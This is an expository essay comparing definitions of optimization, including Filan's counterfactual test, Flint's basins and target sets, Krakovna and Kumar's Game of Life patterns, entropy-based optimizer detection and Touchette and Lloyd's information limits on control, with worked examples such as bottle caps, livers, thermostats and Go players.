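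In Filan's version of a Frankfurt case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Alice seems responsible for shooting Bob, though she couldn't have avoided it.

Filan then imagines himself playing Go. He thinks about what would happen after various moves and plays the ones that make him more likely to win, and he is pretty good at it. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, and will take over if he starts playing really badly or vanishes. Suppose that Filan would win 70% of such games and Shin would win 99%:

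| Chance that Filan's side wins | Shin is ready to take over | Shin has to stay out of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Filan plays | 70% | 70% |
| Someone removes Filan | 99% | 0% (his side forfeits) |

With Shin ready to take over, removing Filan raises the chance of winning from 70% to 99%, so by the definition Filan is optimizing to lose. This is clearly wrong, because he is trying to win. Making an outcome more likely than it would be in one's absence is therefore not necessary for optimizing for it, and the bottle cap example has already shown that it isn't sufficient.

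A defender of the definition could insist on the last column and keep Shin out of the game when removing Filan. This gives the right verdict and fits the lesson that *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* draws from Frankfurt, which is to look at the events that actually led to the action and ignore any unused route to the same outcome. But to apply this rule, we have to know which bystanders are substitutes for the player, so we must already have some idea of what the player is doing. This is another form of Demski's objection to the baseline. Filan thinks the definition in *The ground of optimization*, which is based on convergence on a target, handles the case correctly, though maybe only if his opponent is weaker than he is.

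One reply to Filan is that the player's goal may not be for his side to win. If it were, he would be failing to optimize unless he let Shin play. Perhaps he wants to win by himself, or to have fun. The definition gives the right answer for those goals, because an absent player can do neither.

Some players want to win unaided, but the counterexample only needs one who doesn't, such as someone playing for a team prize who would gladly give up the seat if they knew Shin was behind them. We could tell the player about Shin and see whether they move over. Until we do, a player who wants the team to win and one who wants to win unaided may make the same moves, and both are trying to win.

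The suggested goal also makes the definition far too easy to satisfy. Removing a player always makes it impossible for that player to win unaided, and we can construct a similar goal for any system and any result. If we remove the bottle cap, that cap no longer keeps any water in, so by the definition it was optimizing for "water kept in by this cap".

Defenders of the principle that Frankfurt attacked have argued similarly that Alice had an alternative, because she could have failed to shoot Bob *on her own*. Stump (1999), in *Alternative Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, replies that either it is a confusion to treat doing something on one's own as an action in itself, or it is legitimate and someone can build a new Frankfurt case that removes this alternative too. The first objection also has some force against "winning unaided", because that goal includes the player. The second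 is harder to apply, because no substitute can secure an unaided win for a player who isn't there.

Some philosophers still defend this move. Capes and Swenson argue that someone in Alice's position is to blame for doing the deed on her own, rather than for doing it. Filan's argument doesn't depend on who is right about blame, because Alice was trying to shoot Bob whatever she is responsible for.

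The same reply to Filan contains an example that is even worse for the definition. A woman has spent her whole life in a room with a single button. People outside have given her exhaustive evidence that pressing it creates nice paintings, which she likes, so she presses it regularly, but the button actually destroys them. There would be more nice paintings without her, so the definition implies that she is optimizing for their destruction.

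The commenter suggests averaging over all the worlds the woman might be in, given her evidence, since in most of them the button creates paintings. Someone has to supply the probabilities for this average. If observers use their own, anyone who started from different assumptions will look silly to them. If they use hers, they first have to find out how she represents the world, which the commenter regards as the core problem. The definition doesn't account for what a system believes, and both the woman and the Go player are wrong about their situations.

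### Attempts to repair the comparison

Readers of Filan's original post suggested several fixes. One pointed out that optimizers had produced both of his examples: a designer made the bottle cap, and evolution made the liver. The reader proposed that passing the comparison only shows that a system is *downstream* from an optimizer for the goal. This works for the cap, but Filan replied that it would also make the earth's crust downstream from an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns, and his liver downstream from an optimizer for his income. Because the crust formed long before anyone wanted hotels, also requiring the optimizer to be one of the system's causes rules out the crust example.

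Even with this condition, the repair only describes where a system came from, whereas Filan wants to know what it is doing now. Every controller trained by reinforcement learning comes from a process that optimizes for reward, so we can't tell from its origin whether it is an optimizer or what it is optimizing for.

Another suggestion appeals to *mediation*, which occurs when one thing affects another through a third. The liver affects money only through health, so it is better to think of the liver as a health optimizer. We could test this with interventions. If a machine replaced the liver and kept the owner healthy, the owner could go on earning. If the liver failed and a benefactor topped up the bank account, the owner would still die.

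But the liver also affects health through the blood, and it affects the blood through particular chemical reactions. If we always prefer the nearest effect, we will have to say that each system maximizes its own specific physical effects, as a commenter noticed. The rule does even worse with the Go player, who affects the result only by putting stones on the board. It implies that the player is optimizing for the positions of the stones and not for winning.

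The commenter hoped that a penalty for complex goals would prevent this, since "keeps its owner healthy" is much shorter than a full list of the liver's chemical effects. The commenter proposed measuring complexity relative to the concepts people already have, so the answer varies from person to person. Health is the simpler goal for most of us, but a medical scientist would find "removes toxins" fairly simple too, and more accurate. Oesterheld's measure, the number of symbols a goal takes in some programming language, depends less on the person. Still, the bottle cap's probability of having a goal rose from 9% to 99% when someone merely listed more objects that leak. A larger penalty wouldn't help much either, because "keep the water in" is so simple that a penalty severe enough to exclude it would probably exclude winning at Go as well.

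A more promising proposal requires an optimizer to sense the state of some system and to have at least two ways of affecting it. It must also use what it senses to act in ways that tend to increase the objective. A bottle cap senses nothing and can do only one thing. A liver senses the blood but not the bank account, so it isn't optimizing for money, though it may be optimizing for something about the blood. The Go player watches the board and chooses between moves.

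It is less clear what counts as having more than one option. Bubbles in boiling water move toward lower pressure, and the commenter who made the proposal would call them optimizers only if we say they had the option of going elsewhere. This commenter is happy to leave this fuzzy. Another commenter concludes that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. Bubbles grow, split and disappear much as bacteria do, but we don't feel bad about turning off the stove, because we know how bubbles work.

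Filan disagrees, citing UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. Even when he understands a system running UCB down to the physical level and can reproduce it at will, the system still seems to him to be optimizing. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the algorithm has options and the bubble doesn't. Requiring that sensing tend to increase the objective also brings back the baseline problem. If the Go player stopped looking at the board, he would play terribly, Shin would take over, and his side would be more likely to win.

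The last repair is to look at success across many environments. Oesterheld suggests studying a very odd organism by putting it in different situations and seeing what it does to them. A commenter under Filan's post applies a similar idea to bottle caps. An ordinary cap stays on only until someone unscrews it, whereas a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle, would stay on even if people did their best to remove it.

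Varying the environment helps with some of the cases. In a society without money, the liver would work the same way and make nobody rich, which is evidence that money isn't its goal. The Go player also passes the test, as it should, if a champion is rarely available as a replacement. If one is standing by in 1 game out of 100, removing the player lowers the average chance of winning from 70% to about 1%. But a player whose team always has a stronger reserve would still fail the test.

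Another commenter asks how to count or weight the circumstances, since boulders outperform humans at some tasks under any realistic distribution of circumstances. A boulder blocks a path better than a guard who gets hungry and goes home. If 990 out of 1,000 bottles stand undisturbed on a shelf and people try to open the other ten, the ordinary cap succeeds 99% of the time, and the superintelligent one can do only one percentage point better. We could widen the gap by giving more weight to the attempts to open bottles, but then our choice of weights decides the result. The two caps differ even on an undisturbed shelf, where both stay on, because only the superintelligent one would act if someone reached for it.

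## Convergence on a target from many starting points

An ordinary bottle cap stays off if someone knocks it off, but the imaginary superintelligent cap would put itself back. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint makes this kind of recovery part of the definition of optimization. His definition doesn't require a comparison with what would happen without the optimizer, because it only considers where the whole system goes from different starting points.

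The definition has four parts. The *configuration space* contains every state the system could be in. The *basin of attraction* is a set of states from which the system tends to move toward a target. The *target set* is a smaller set of states within the basin, where the system ends up. Finally, the system must keep heading for the same target set when something disturbs it on the way. If f_t(x) is the state that a system starting at x reaches after time t, then a basin B and a target set T should satisfy:

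T ⊂ B, with T much smaller than B

f_t(x) ∈ T for every x in B, once t is large enough

These lines don't mention disturbances because a reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that the fourth part is redundant. A disturbance only moves the system to another state. If that state is in the basin, the system still moves toward the target. If it isn't, the definition doesn't require the system to reach the target. The reviewer also notes, and Flint acknowledges, that mathematicians already study such target sets as attractors.

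### Square roots, houses, balls and trees

Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. Each step subtracts one thousandth of the slope:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The first step moves the estimate from 1 to 1.004, and near the answer each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next step brings it down to 2.916, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote an important variable this way.

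Flint overstates the size of the basin by including every number the computer can store. With this step size, any starting estimate between 0 and about 15.8 leads to √2. An estimate of 16 overshoots to −0.256 and ends up at −√2. At 0 there is no slope, so the program stops, and starting from 23, the estimates swing back and forth ever more widely. The mistake doesn't affect the definition, since Flint expects every basin to have an edge, but it shows that finding the edge can take some work, even for a few lines of code.

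His other examples of optimizing systems are physical:

| System | Target set | A disturbance it recovers from | A disturbance it doesn't recover from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint | A house that matches the blueprint | Someone removes walls at night | Someone scrambles the atoms of the builders |
| A ball in a valley | The ball at the bottom | A push | The ball becomes a cube |
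| A ball in a valley with a robot programmed to get it to the bottom | The ball at the bottom | A barrier across the slope | Someone cuts the robot's wires |
| A tree in fertile soil | A tree of maximum size | Someone saws through the trunk | Anything that leaves no living tree |

The robot makes the system robust to more kinds of disturbance, though it also adds new ways for the system to fail. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree and places the ball without the robot near the weak end. The tree's target set contains many arrangements of branches and leaves, but these are a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the same atoms.

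Flint argues that no part of the tree does the optimizing. Natural selection explains where the tree came from but doesn't drive its growth. The DNA is a better candidate for the optimizer, but it can do nothing without the cells' machinery and the water and energy supplied by the whole tree.

A satellite is one of his examples of a system that doesn't optimize, because if something nudges it, it enters a new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one. He later cites a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into. This seems to be a slip, because a limit cycle attracts nearby states and an ideal orbit doesn't. A commenter points out that whether a satellite optimizes depends on what we include in the system. With thrusters that correct its course, it is an optimizing system for its orbit. If it has no thrusters and drags against the upper atmosphere,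 it is an optimizing system for becoming burnt debris on the ground.

Flint's other example of a system that doesn't optimize is a billiard table with balls bouncing around on it. If someone moves one ball while they are bouncing, the balls come to rest in different places, so Flint concludes that the system isn't robust along any dimension. But friction stops every ball, whatever its speed, even after someone interferes. The system therefore converges on a state where all the balls are still, though not on any particular arrangement of them. Flint can't dismiss this target for ignoring the balls' positions, because he lets the tree's target ignore the positions of its branches.

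### The cap, the liver and the losing player

Flint excludes the bottle cap because its basin is no larger than its target. Water that starts inside the bottle stays inside, but if someone moves a molecule outside, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

One reader objected that this depends on how we choose the basin, which could include water anywhere in a sealed room and so be larger than the target. The reader imagines a special cap that lets molecules into the bottle but not out, so all the water eventually collects inside. (Such a cap would need a power supply, because sorting molecules without using energy would violate the second law of thermodynamics.) This does make an optimizing system, but a bottle with an ordinary cap still isn't one. The basin has to consist of states that actually lead to the target, and with an ordinary cap, water outside the bottle has no tendency to go in.

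Flint treats the liver as a necessary part of a larger optimizing system, which consists of a person trying to earn money and the economy. The system optimizes for a high bank balance, since the person can overcome many setbacks. Flint compares asking whether the liver is the optimizer to asking whether a car's fuel pump is the true "engine of locomotion". Filan replied that a liver clearly is an optimizer, since it performs its tasks reliably, and that he had only denied that it optimizes for income.

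Flint's definition also avoids the problem with the Go player, because it doesn't require removing him. When Filan plays a weaker opponent, the game tends toward his victory from many positions, including those created by shifting a stone. A champion ready to take over only makes this tendency more robust. But against a stronger opponent, the game tends toward Filan's defeat, though he is trying to win. Because the definition is based on what the whole system converges on, it can fail to count a player who keeps losing as an optimizer.

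### Three ways to grade a system

Flint grades optimizing systems by three properties. *Robustness* is how many dimensions we can disturb the system along, and how far, without changing where it ends up. A self-driving car may still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone alters critical code in its computer.

*Duality* is the extent to which we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, and a tree has low duality. The robot can handle many changes to the vase and the room, but small changes to the robot itself may stop it working. A commenter thought at first that optimizers might be identified as the parts where small changes do the most damage, but then realized that a well-built AI should survive the loss of a server or some corrupted data and would still be the part doing the optimizing.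 Flint agreed that duality is not a good test for whether a system contains something like an AI.

A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a new target. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells can make it take the vase somewhere else, and the altered robot will be just as robust as the original. No microscopic change to a ball will generally make it roll to a different place. The tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

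Retargetability separates the robot from the ball better than robustness does, since a ball in a very wide valley would also be robust. But it doesn't separate agents from simple devices. A thermostat does quite well on all three properties: it keeps a room near its set temperature after someone opens a window, a small turn of the dial changes the target, and it is easy to tell apart from the room.

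### Altair's measures for a single trajectory

A target set divides states into those that count as success and those that don't, which doesn't suit every goal. A commenter gives the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and will try to go faster whatever their current speed. Flint's example of earning money has the same problem, because a bank balance has no upper limit. He was reluctant to replace the target set with an ordering of states, because any behaviour fits some ordering, but the discussion moved him somewhat toward the idea.

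In his *Draft*, Altair uses an ordering and measures how far one *trajectory*, the sequence of states a system passes through, climbs it. He starts with the *absolute optimization* of a state, which applies Yudkowsky's score to the state:

Ω(x) = −log₂ P(states ranked at least as high as x)

The *relative optimization* between two states is the difference between their scores:

Ω(y | x) = Ω(y) − Ω(x)

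It is positive if the system moves up the ordering, negative if it moves down, and zero if nothing changes. In a follow-up draft, Altair adds *counterfactual optimization*, which compares a trajectory with the average over a set X of starting states:

Ω_cf(x, t) = Ω(f_t(x) | x) − average of Ω(f_t(x′) | x′) over all x′ in X

Suppose a ball can start at any of eight heights in a valley, all equally likely, and always rolls to the lowest. If lower is better, the scores are:

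| Starting height | Absolute optimization at the start | Relative optimization | Counterfactual optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3 bits | 0 bits | −1.91 bits |
| Fifth lowest | 0.68 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Highest | 0 bits | 3 bits | 1.09 bits |

The average relative optimization is 1.91 bits, which reflects the valley's tendency to bring every ball to the same place. Counterfactual optimization subtracts this average, so it must average zero over the eight starts. The remainder shows only which balls had further to roll. The counterfactual measure by itself therefore can't detect the convergence that Flint's definition describes.

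The measure is more useful when X includes different situations. Suppose half of all bottles are full and half are empty. Under an ordering that prefers full bottles, a full one scores 1 bit and an empty one scores 0. A full bottle with a cap stays full, so its relative optimization is 0. A full bottle without a cap dries out, so its relative optimization is −1 bit. If X contains one of each, the average is −0.5 bits, and the capped bottle's counterfactual optimization is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 bits. Altair expected such measures to make talk of bottle caps as optimizers more precise, and the cap does get a positive score for preventing a loss. But a commenter thought that caps fail as optimizers because they aren't robust, since a cap doesn't keep the water in once the surroundings change. The two ideas are compatible, because the 0.5 bits measures the cap's effect in calm surroundings and not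 its effect in rougher ones.

The ordering ranks states only by how good they are now, not by what they will lead to. In the *Draft*, if all that matters is whether samples from a distant planet are on Earth, a rocket that is about to carry them there ranks no higher than one that has exploded. Altair therefore suggests plotting optimization over the whole trajectory. An agent may accept worse states to reach better ones later, as a chess player does by sacrificing a queen, so a curve that dips and then rises could indicate an agent. This would be weak evidence, because a ball with enough speed can also roll out of a shallow hollow and into a deeper one.

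### Disturbing patterns in the Game of Life

Altair's follow-up draft also proposes a way to measure robustness, using Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. In each generation, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Small patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid, and a larger pattern called a glider gun keeps producing them.

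Altair proposes ranking boards by their number of gliders. Starting from a board with only a glider gun, he would flip one cell, run the game for 1,000 generations and count the gliders, then repeat this for every other cell. A histogram would show how many flips removed a given number of gliders. He expects most flips either to make no difference or to leave almost no gliders. He had not run the calculation, but noted that he would love to.

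The method is harder to apply to systems with continuous variables. We could calculate how quickly optimization changes with each variable, but changes in a particle's position and momentum have different units, so it is unclear which is larger. Altair also doubts that we want to know about sensitivity to tiny changes around one exact state. We care about robustness because we are uncertain what will happen, so he would rather look at the distribution of results over all the states the system might be in.

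Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, turn two of Flint's properties into definitions. They represent a possible agent as a pattern, p, and its surroundings as another pattern, the context c. Inserting p into c, in place of whatever was there, gives a complete board. They then define robustness for a target set of boards, P:

p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in C, the board made by inserting p into c eventually reaches a board in P

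A pattern looks more like an optimizing system as C gets larger and P gets smaller. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which the definition holds. Krakovna and Kumar include the disturbance in the starting context, for example as a distant glider that will hit the pattern after a certain number of generations, instead of disturbing the pattern partway through.

They match Flint's examples to patterns in the game:

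| Flint's example | Pattern | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block, a square of four live cells that stays as it is | No |
| Satellite | Glider | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater, which destroys a glider that runs into it and regains its shape | Yes |
| Ball with a robot | A mobile eater that would seek out other patterns (hypothetical) | Yes |

The eater is robust on an otherwise empty board, as long as the gliders arrive along suitable diagonals. But the block also recovers from some disturbances. If we delete one of its four cells, the other three survive, and the missing cell comes back because it has exactly three live neighbours. If we add a single live cell far from the block, the new cell dies at once and only the block remains. By these tests, the block, which stands for the bottle cap, also converges on a target.

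Krakovna and Kumar noticed the second problem themselves. They originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system, but dropped it when they realized that every finite pattern would qualify by the same criterion, which they found "not very interesting". A commenter suggested keeping the result and treating the empty region and the block as separate systems. If the distant cell dies before it could affect the block, the two are independent, just as a collision between two planets 20 light years away would not depend on what people do on Earth. This seems right, and it implies that a disturbance should count toward a pattern's robustness only if the pattern could have reacted to it.

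To call a pattern retargetable, Krakovna and Kumar require a set of possible targets and a single set of contexts. For each target, some small change to the pattern must make it robust for that target in all these contexts. For example, rotating a glider gun sends its gliders into another quarter of the board. The rotation alters many cells, but it is a small change if we measure changes by how simple they are to describe. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer can be retargeted by changing its input.

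They suspect it is difficult for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable, because a context could change the target by accident. For example, a stray glider might hit the computer's input and make it compute something else. The conflict depends on whether disturbances can reach the part that holds the target. Only the person with the key can easily adjust a thermostat in a locked box.

### Solvers that don't iterate and targets without a size

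Flint's definition describes a process in time, but finding the smallest value of a function is a problem that doesn't involve time. A commenter gives the example of a program that finds a minimum directly. To minimize x² − 6x + 10, it takes the derivative, 2x − 6, sets it to zero and gets x = 3. The program has no estimate that improves along the way, and altering a number halfway through would produce a wrong answer.

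Another reader tried to fit this program into the definition. The memory cell that will hold the answer can start with any number and always ends up with 3, so the target is smaller than the basin. But others in the discussion noticed that the same reasoning would apply to any deterministic program that produces an output.

Flint concedes that his definition doesn't match the usual meaning of the word here, but he notes that most practical solvers iterate, even for systems of linear equations, and says he is mainly interested in processes that recover from errors. The commenter replies that these solvers often iterate only on parts of a problem and combine the results without iterating, so an AI might do the same. This is a gap in the definition if we want to examine a program in isolation, but it matters less when the program acts on the world repeatedly. A controller that solves directly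 for the best action each time its surroundings change can bring a room or a vehicle back to its target as reliably as one that searches step by step.

Counting elements is not always a reliable way to check that the target is smaller than the basin. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* observes that in an infinite space, the two can have the same number of elements even though an algorithm has clearly done some optimizing. For example, there are as many real numbers between 1.41 and 1.42 as between 0 and 15.8. The post recommends comparing the sets by probability instead. If every starting estimate between 0 and 15.8 is equally likely, the narrower interval has a probability of about 1 in 1,580, which corresponds to 10.6 bits. The post adds that counting can also mislead in finite spaces, because a system that moves from a large but improbable basin to a small but probable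 target has only done what was likely anyway.

This solves the mathematical problem, but someone now has to choose the probabilities. If the first estimate is certain to be between 1 and 2, reaching the same interval counts as only 6.6 bits. Another reader imagines a program that keeps setting a variable to zero. If the variable has 8 bits, the program picks out one state in 256 and scores 8 bits, but with a 64-bit variable it scores 64 for a task that is no harder. Measuring the size of a target requires a baseline, which Flint's definition had seemed to avoid.

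Flint wants to study closed systems, but by Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics, a set of microscopic states in a closed system keeps the same volume as the system evolves. A basin therefore can't shrink into a smaller target if we keep track of every atom. A ball that comes to rest reaches a small target only because we look at the ball and ignore the ground it warms, where the differences between its possible starting points persist in the motions of the atoms.

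A reader raised a related case about water lying in a cap. The water evaporates from almost any starting arrangement, so the system seems to converge on a dry cap. The reader argued that this case can't be excluded on the grounds that evaporation increases disorder, since people and robots also increase the disorder of their surroundings. Flint answered that his example was about a cap on a bottle, and he accepted that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in one place would be an optimizing system. His argument about the universe as a whole could also apply to water that simply disperses through a room. The universe tends toward maximum disorder, but Flint says that nearly all its possible states are already close to that, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin and the universe is an extremely weak optimizing system at best.

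### Attractors without anticipation

A definition that counts the container as an optimizer must also count many other simple attractors. Flint agrees that a black hole swallowing a galaxy would count under his, and that it is therefore not yet a good definition of agency. A commenter told Altair that a solar flare would probably meet his criteria, and Altair agreed that flares were probably something like balls rolling into basins. Altair regards agents as a special type of optimizer and wants to understand the general category first.

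The reviewer of Flint's essay thinks the definition leaves out the most important property of AI. The reviewer describes agency as optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. A theory of the risks from optimization that left out learning would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. The objection is fair if we use the definition to decide which AI systems are dangerous, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong about optimization.

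López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make a similar argument from theoretical biology in *A Matter of Time*. They call persistence and return to an attractor "too permissive" as sufficient conditions for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They allow that compensating for disturbances may be goal-directed when it helps keep a living system viable. In their biological account, such a system has agency only when it also has an internal structure that anticipates possible futures and adjusts the system's interactions with its surroundings accordingly.

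López-Díaz and Gershenson require two conditions, and a system can meet one without the other. The first concerns where the target comes from. A cell helps to maintain the organization that its own activity depends on, while a thermostat's owner chooses the temperature. The second is anticipation. A thermostat that reads the weather forecast can heat the house before a cold front arrives, but its owner still sets the target. A chess program looks many moves ahead without doing anything to maintain itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson have good reason to require both conditions in a theory of living things. For an agent, in the sense of something that selects actions for their effects, anticipation seems more relevant than self-maintenance, and Flint's definition requires neither.

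### Looking for the optimizer inside the system

Flint stops at finding an optimizing system, because the question of whether a particular part is an optimizer may have no answer. Altair is more hopeful about locating the optimizer. In the Game of Life, he would use a test like Dovetail's, flipping groups of cells on a board that shows strong optimization. He would attribute the optimization to the groups that destroy it when flipped. If no region is essential, the optimizer is spread out, as evolution is on Earth, where life would grow back after the destruction of any one square mile. He suggests that a form of binary search might narrow down the region, but he had not tried this or his test of robustness.

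He acknowledges one difficulty, which is that changing some blank cells could create a glider that flies into the optimizer and wrecks it, even though those cells were not part of the optimizer. He hopes that flipping cells one at a time will mostly prevent this, and it should help, because a single live cell in an empty area dies immediately.

A harder problem is that the method looks for fragile parts, and a good optimizer may not have any. If a board contained two controllers that could each do the whole job, disabling only one would change nothing, so testing one region at a time would identify neither. A search would have to disable both together, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of regions. A fragile part also need not be an optimizer. The ball in the valley wouldn't roll to the bottom if it were a cube, but its roundness isn't an optimizer.

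A commenter under Flint's essay proposes that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for the task's target. A robot does this in a valley full of barriers. Accounting software also does it when a person is at the keyboard, because together they converge on correct accounts. To exclude such cases, the commenter suggests requiring the system to be robust to changes in the person's behaviour. This would also stop a transplanted liver from counting as an optimizer for income, since the liver won't restore the patient's earnings if the patient loses interest in money. The requirement works because we know the person supplies the goal, but an engineer searching for an optimizer inside a trained program wouldn't know which of the other parts to disturb.

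## Entropy reduction and what observation adds

A ball can roll to the bottom of a valley without sensing anything, whereas a robot that guides the ball around barriers has to keep track of where the ball is. Flint's definition counts both systems as optimizing. The robot seems closer to what people usually mean by an optimizer, because it uses information about the thing it changes.

The essay that asked for an "optimizer detector" builds a definition on this difference. It considers a possible optimizer, A, and its *domain*, X, which is the part of the world that A acts on. Both are uncertain, so both have an entropy. The definition consists of three inequalities:

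I(A after observing; X) > I(A before observing; X)

H(X after A acts) < H(X)

H(X after A observes and acts) < H(X after A acts without observing)

The first is that observing the domain gives the optimizer more information about it. The second is that the optimizer's action makes the domain less uncertain. The third is that the action reduces the uncertainty further if the optimizer observes the domain before acting. According to the essay, these should hold for most reasonable starting distributions, though not in every case. For example, a thermostat gains nothing from a second thermometer if the first already works perfectly.

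The third inequality is already a counterfactual test. On any occasion the system either observes before it acts or doesn't, so we have to work out what it would have done in the other case, perhaps by covering its sensors and running it again.

The traveller who looks out of the window carries an umbrella on half of all days and gets soaked on one day in eight, so whether a soaking happens has an entropy of 0.54 bits. A traveller who carried the umbrella equally often but never looked would get soaked on one day in four, which gives 0.81 bits. Looking makes the result more predictable. But this doesn't quite fit the definition, because the traveller observes the weather, and carrying an umbrella doesn't make the weather less uncertain. The essay suggests that we may need two domains, a larger one that the optimizer observes and a smaller one that it changes.

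### The liver and the thermostat

The essay argues that, under its definition, a liver does not optimize its owner's bank account, because the two share no information and more information about the account would be unlikely to change how the liver affects it.

The first claim is doubtful, because health affects both the liver and the bank balance. Suppose someone is ill half of the time. The liver works poorly in three quarters of the ill periods and one quarter of the healthy ones, and the bank balance is low in the same proportions. Even if illness is the only link between them, the states of the liver and the balance share about 0.05 bits of information. So when an illness damages the liver, the liver's new state carries some information about the balance, though the liver has not observed the balance in any ordinary sense.

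The same problem affects the essay's remarks about people. According to the essay, people optimize for correlates of reproductive success, such as status, because human brains have little information about reproductive success itself and much more about these correlates. But anything that correlates with reproductive success also carries information about it.

The verdict on the liver must therefore depend on the third inequality. The essay is right on this point, because a liver cannot respond to a bank statement. The inequality also gives a sensible answer for blood sugar. A liver stores sugar when the blood has plenty and releases it when the level falls, and it could not keep the level steady without sensing it.

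Allowing two domains admits the traveller as an optimizer, but it also readmits the liver as an optimizer for money. If the liver couldn't sense the blood, its owner would fall ill at unpredictable times and the bank balance would be harder to predict. So the liver passes the third test too when the blood is the observed domain and the bank account is the changed one.

A thermostat observes whether a house's temperature is above or below a threshold, which gives it at most 1 bit per observation, and turns the heating on or off. Suppose we sort temperatures into half-degree bands. If an unheated house is equally likely to be in any of the 32 bands between 6 and 22 degrees, its temperature has an entropy of 5 bits. If the thermostat keeps the temperature evenly spread over the four bands between 20 and 22 degrees, the entropy is 2 bits, so the thermostat has removed 3 bits.

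The essay then puts the thermostat on a spaceship in deep space. Without heating, the ship would cool to about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and stay there, leaving no uncertainty about its temperature. With the thermostat, the temperature varies between 20 and 22 degrees, so the entropy is 2 bits higher than without it.

Strictly speaking, this doesn't violate the second inequality, which compares the domain before and after the action. If the ship could have started in any of the 32 bands, the thermostat still reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2. The thermostat fails only when we compare the ship with one that has no thermostat. The essay's inequality uses the first comparison, but its discussion uses the second, so it has the problem of choosing a baseline.

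The third inequality has the same weakness. Suppose we disconnect the thermostat's sensor. If the heater then stays off or stays on, the ship settles at a single temperature, very low or high respectively, so the entropy is zero and sensing makes things worse. If the heater instead switches on and off at random for hours at a time, the temperature varies widely and sensing helps. In the house, what the heater does without the sensor matters less, because the temperature would still follow the weather if the heater were stuck on or off.

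The essay considers accepting that the thermostat is an optimizer at home and not in space, just as a chess program optimizes on a chessboard and not on a Go board. But it also notes that the thermostat in space still seems to be doing something like optimizing. That seems right. The thermostat does the same job in both places, and the crew would notice if it stopped, so the problem is with using entropy to describe that job.

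### How much a controller can do blind

The three inequalities require observation to help, but they don't say how much it can help. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) supplies a limit. Their model has a system that starts in state X, a controller in state C, and the system's state X′ after the controller has acted once. Each value of C selects one of a fixed set of actions, and an action may have random effects. In *open-loop control*, the controller acts without observing the system, so I(X;C) = 0. In *closed-loop control*, its action depends on what it has observed. The theorem is:

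H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes. ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller with the same actions could remove. If a controller removes k bits more than this, it must have at least k bits of information about the system.

The simplest example is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can only keep it or flip it. If the controller can't see the bit, neither action reduces the bit's entropy, because a flipped random bit is still random. If it can see the bit, it can keep every 0 and flip every 1, so the bit always ends up as 0 and the controller has removed 1 bit of entropy.

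If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. The final bit is then 1 with probability 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 0.531 bits, which equals the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the original bit.

A clamp does just as well as the perfect sensor without any information, because it sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before:

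| Controller | Information about the bit | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps or flips without looking | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Keeps or flips with a perfect sensor | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Keeps or flips with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Clamps the bit to 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A bottle cap is like the clamp. Suppose someone knocks the bottle over on half of all days. Without the cap, the water spills on those days and stays in on the others. With the cap, the water stays in every day, and the cap doesn't need to detect whether the bottle has been knocked over.

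The clamp also shows why the theorem needs its open-loop term. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) summarizes the theorem without that term, giving the mutual information as the limit on entropy reduction. This is correct for a controller that can only keep or flip the bit, but a clamp can exceed the limit. As Touchette and Lloyd point out, the keep-or-flip controller needs information only because its actions never merge two states into one. The clamp does merge them, and by the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy it removes from the bit must go into its surroundings.

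### Why the limit holds

Touchette and Lloyd first proved the theorem by treating the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays the same. Their fuller paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a second proof, which is easier to follow.

Consider only the occasions on which the controller chooses a particular action, c. On these occasions, the system's starting states have some distribution, which may differ from the overall one because the controller chose c after looking. From here on, the result is the same as if a blind controller always did c and the system happened to start with this distribution. The entropy therefore can't fall by more than the open-loop limit:

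H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open

Averaging over all the actions gives:

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open

Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Hence:

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open

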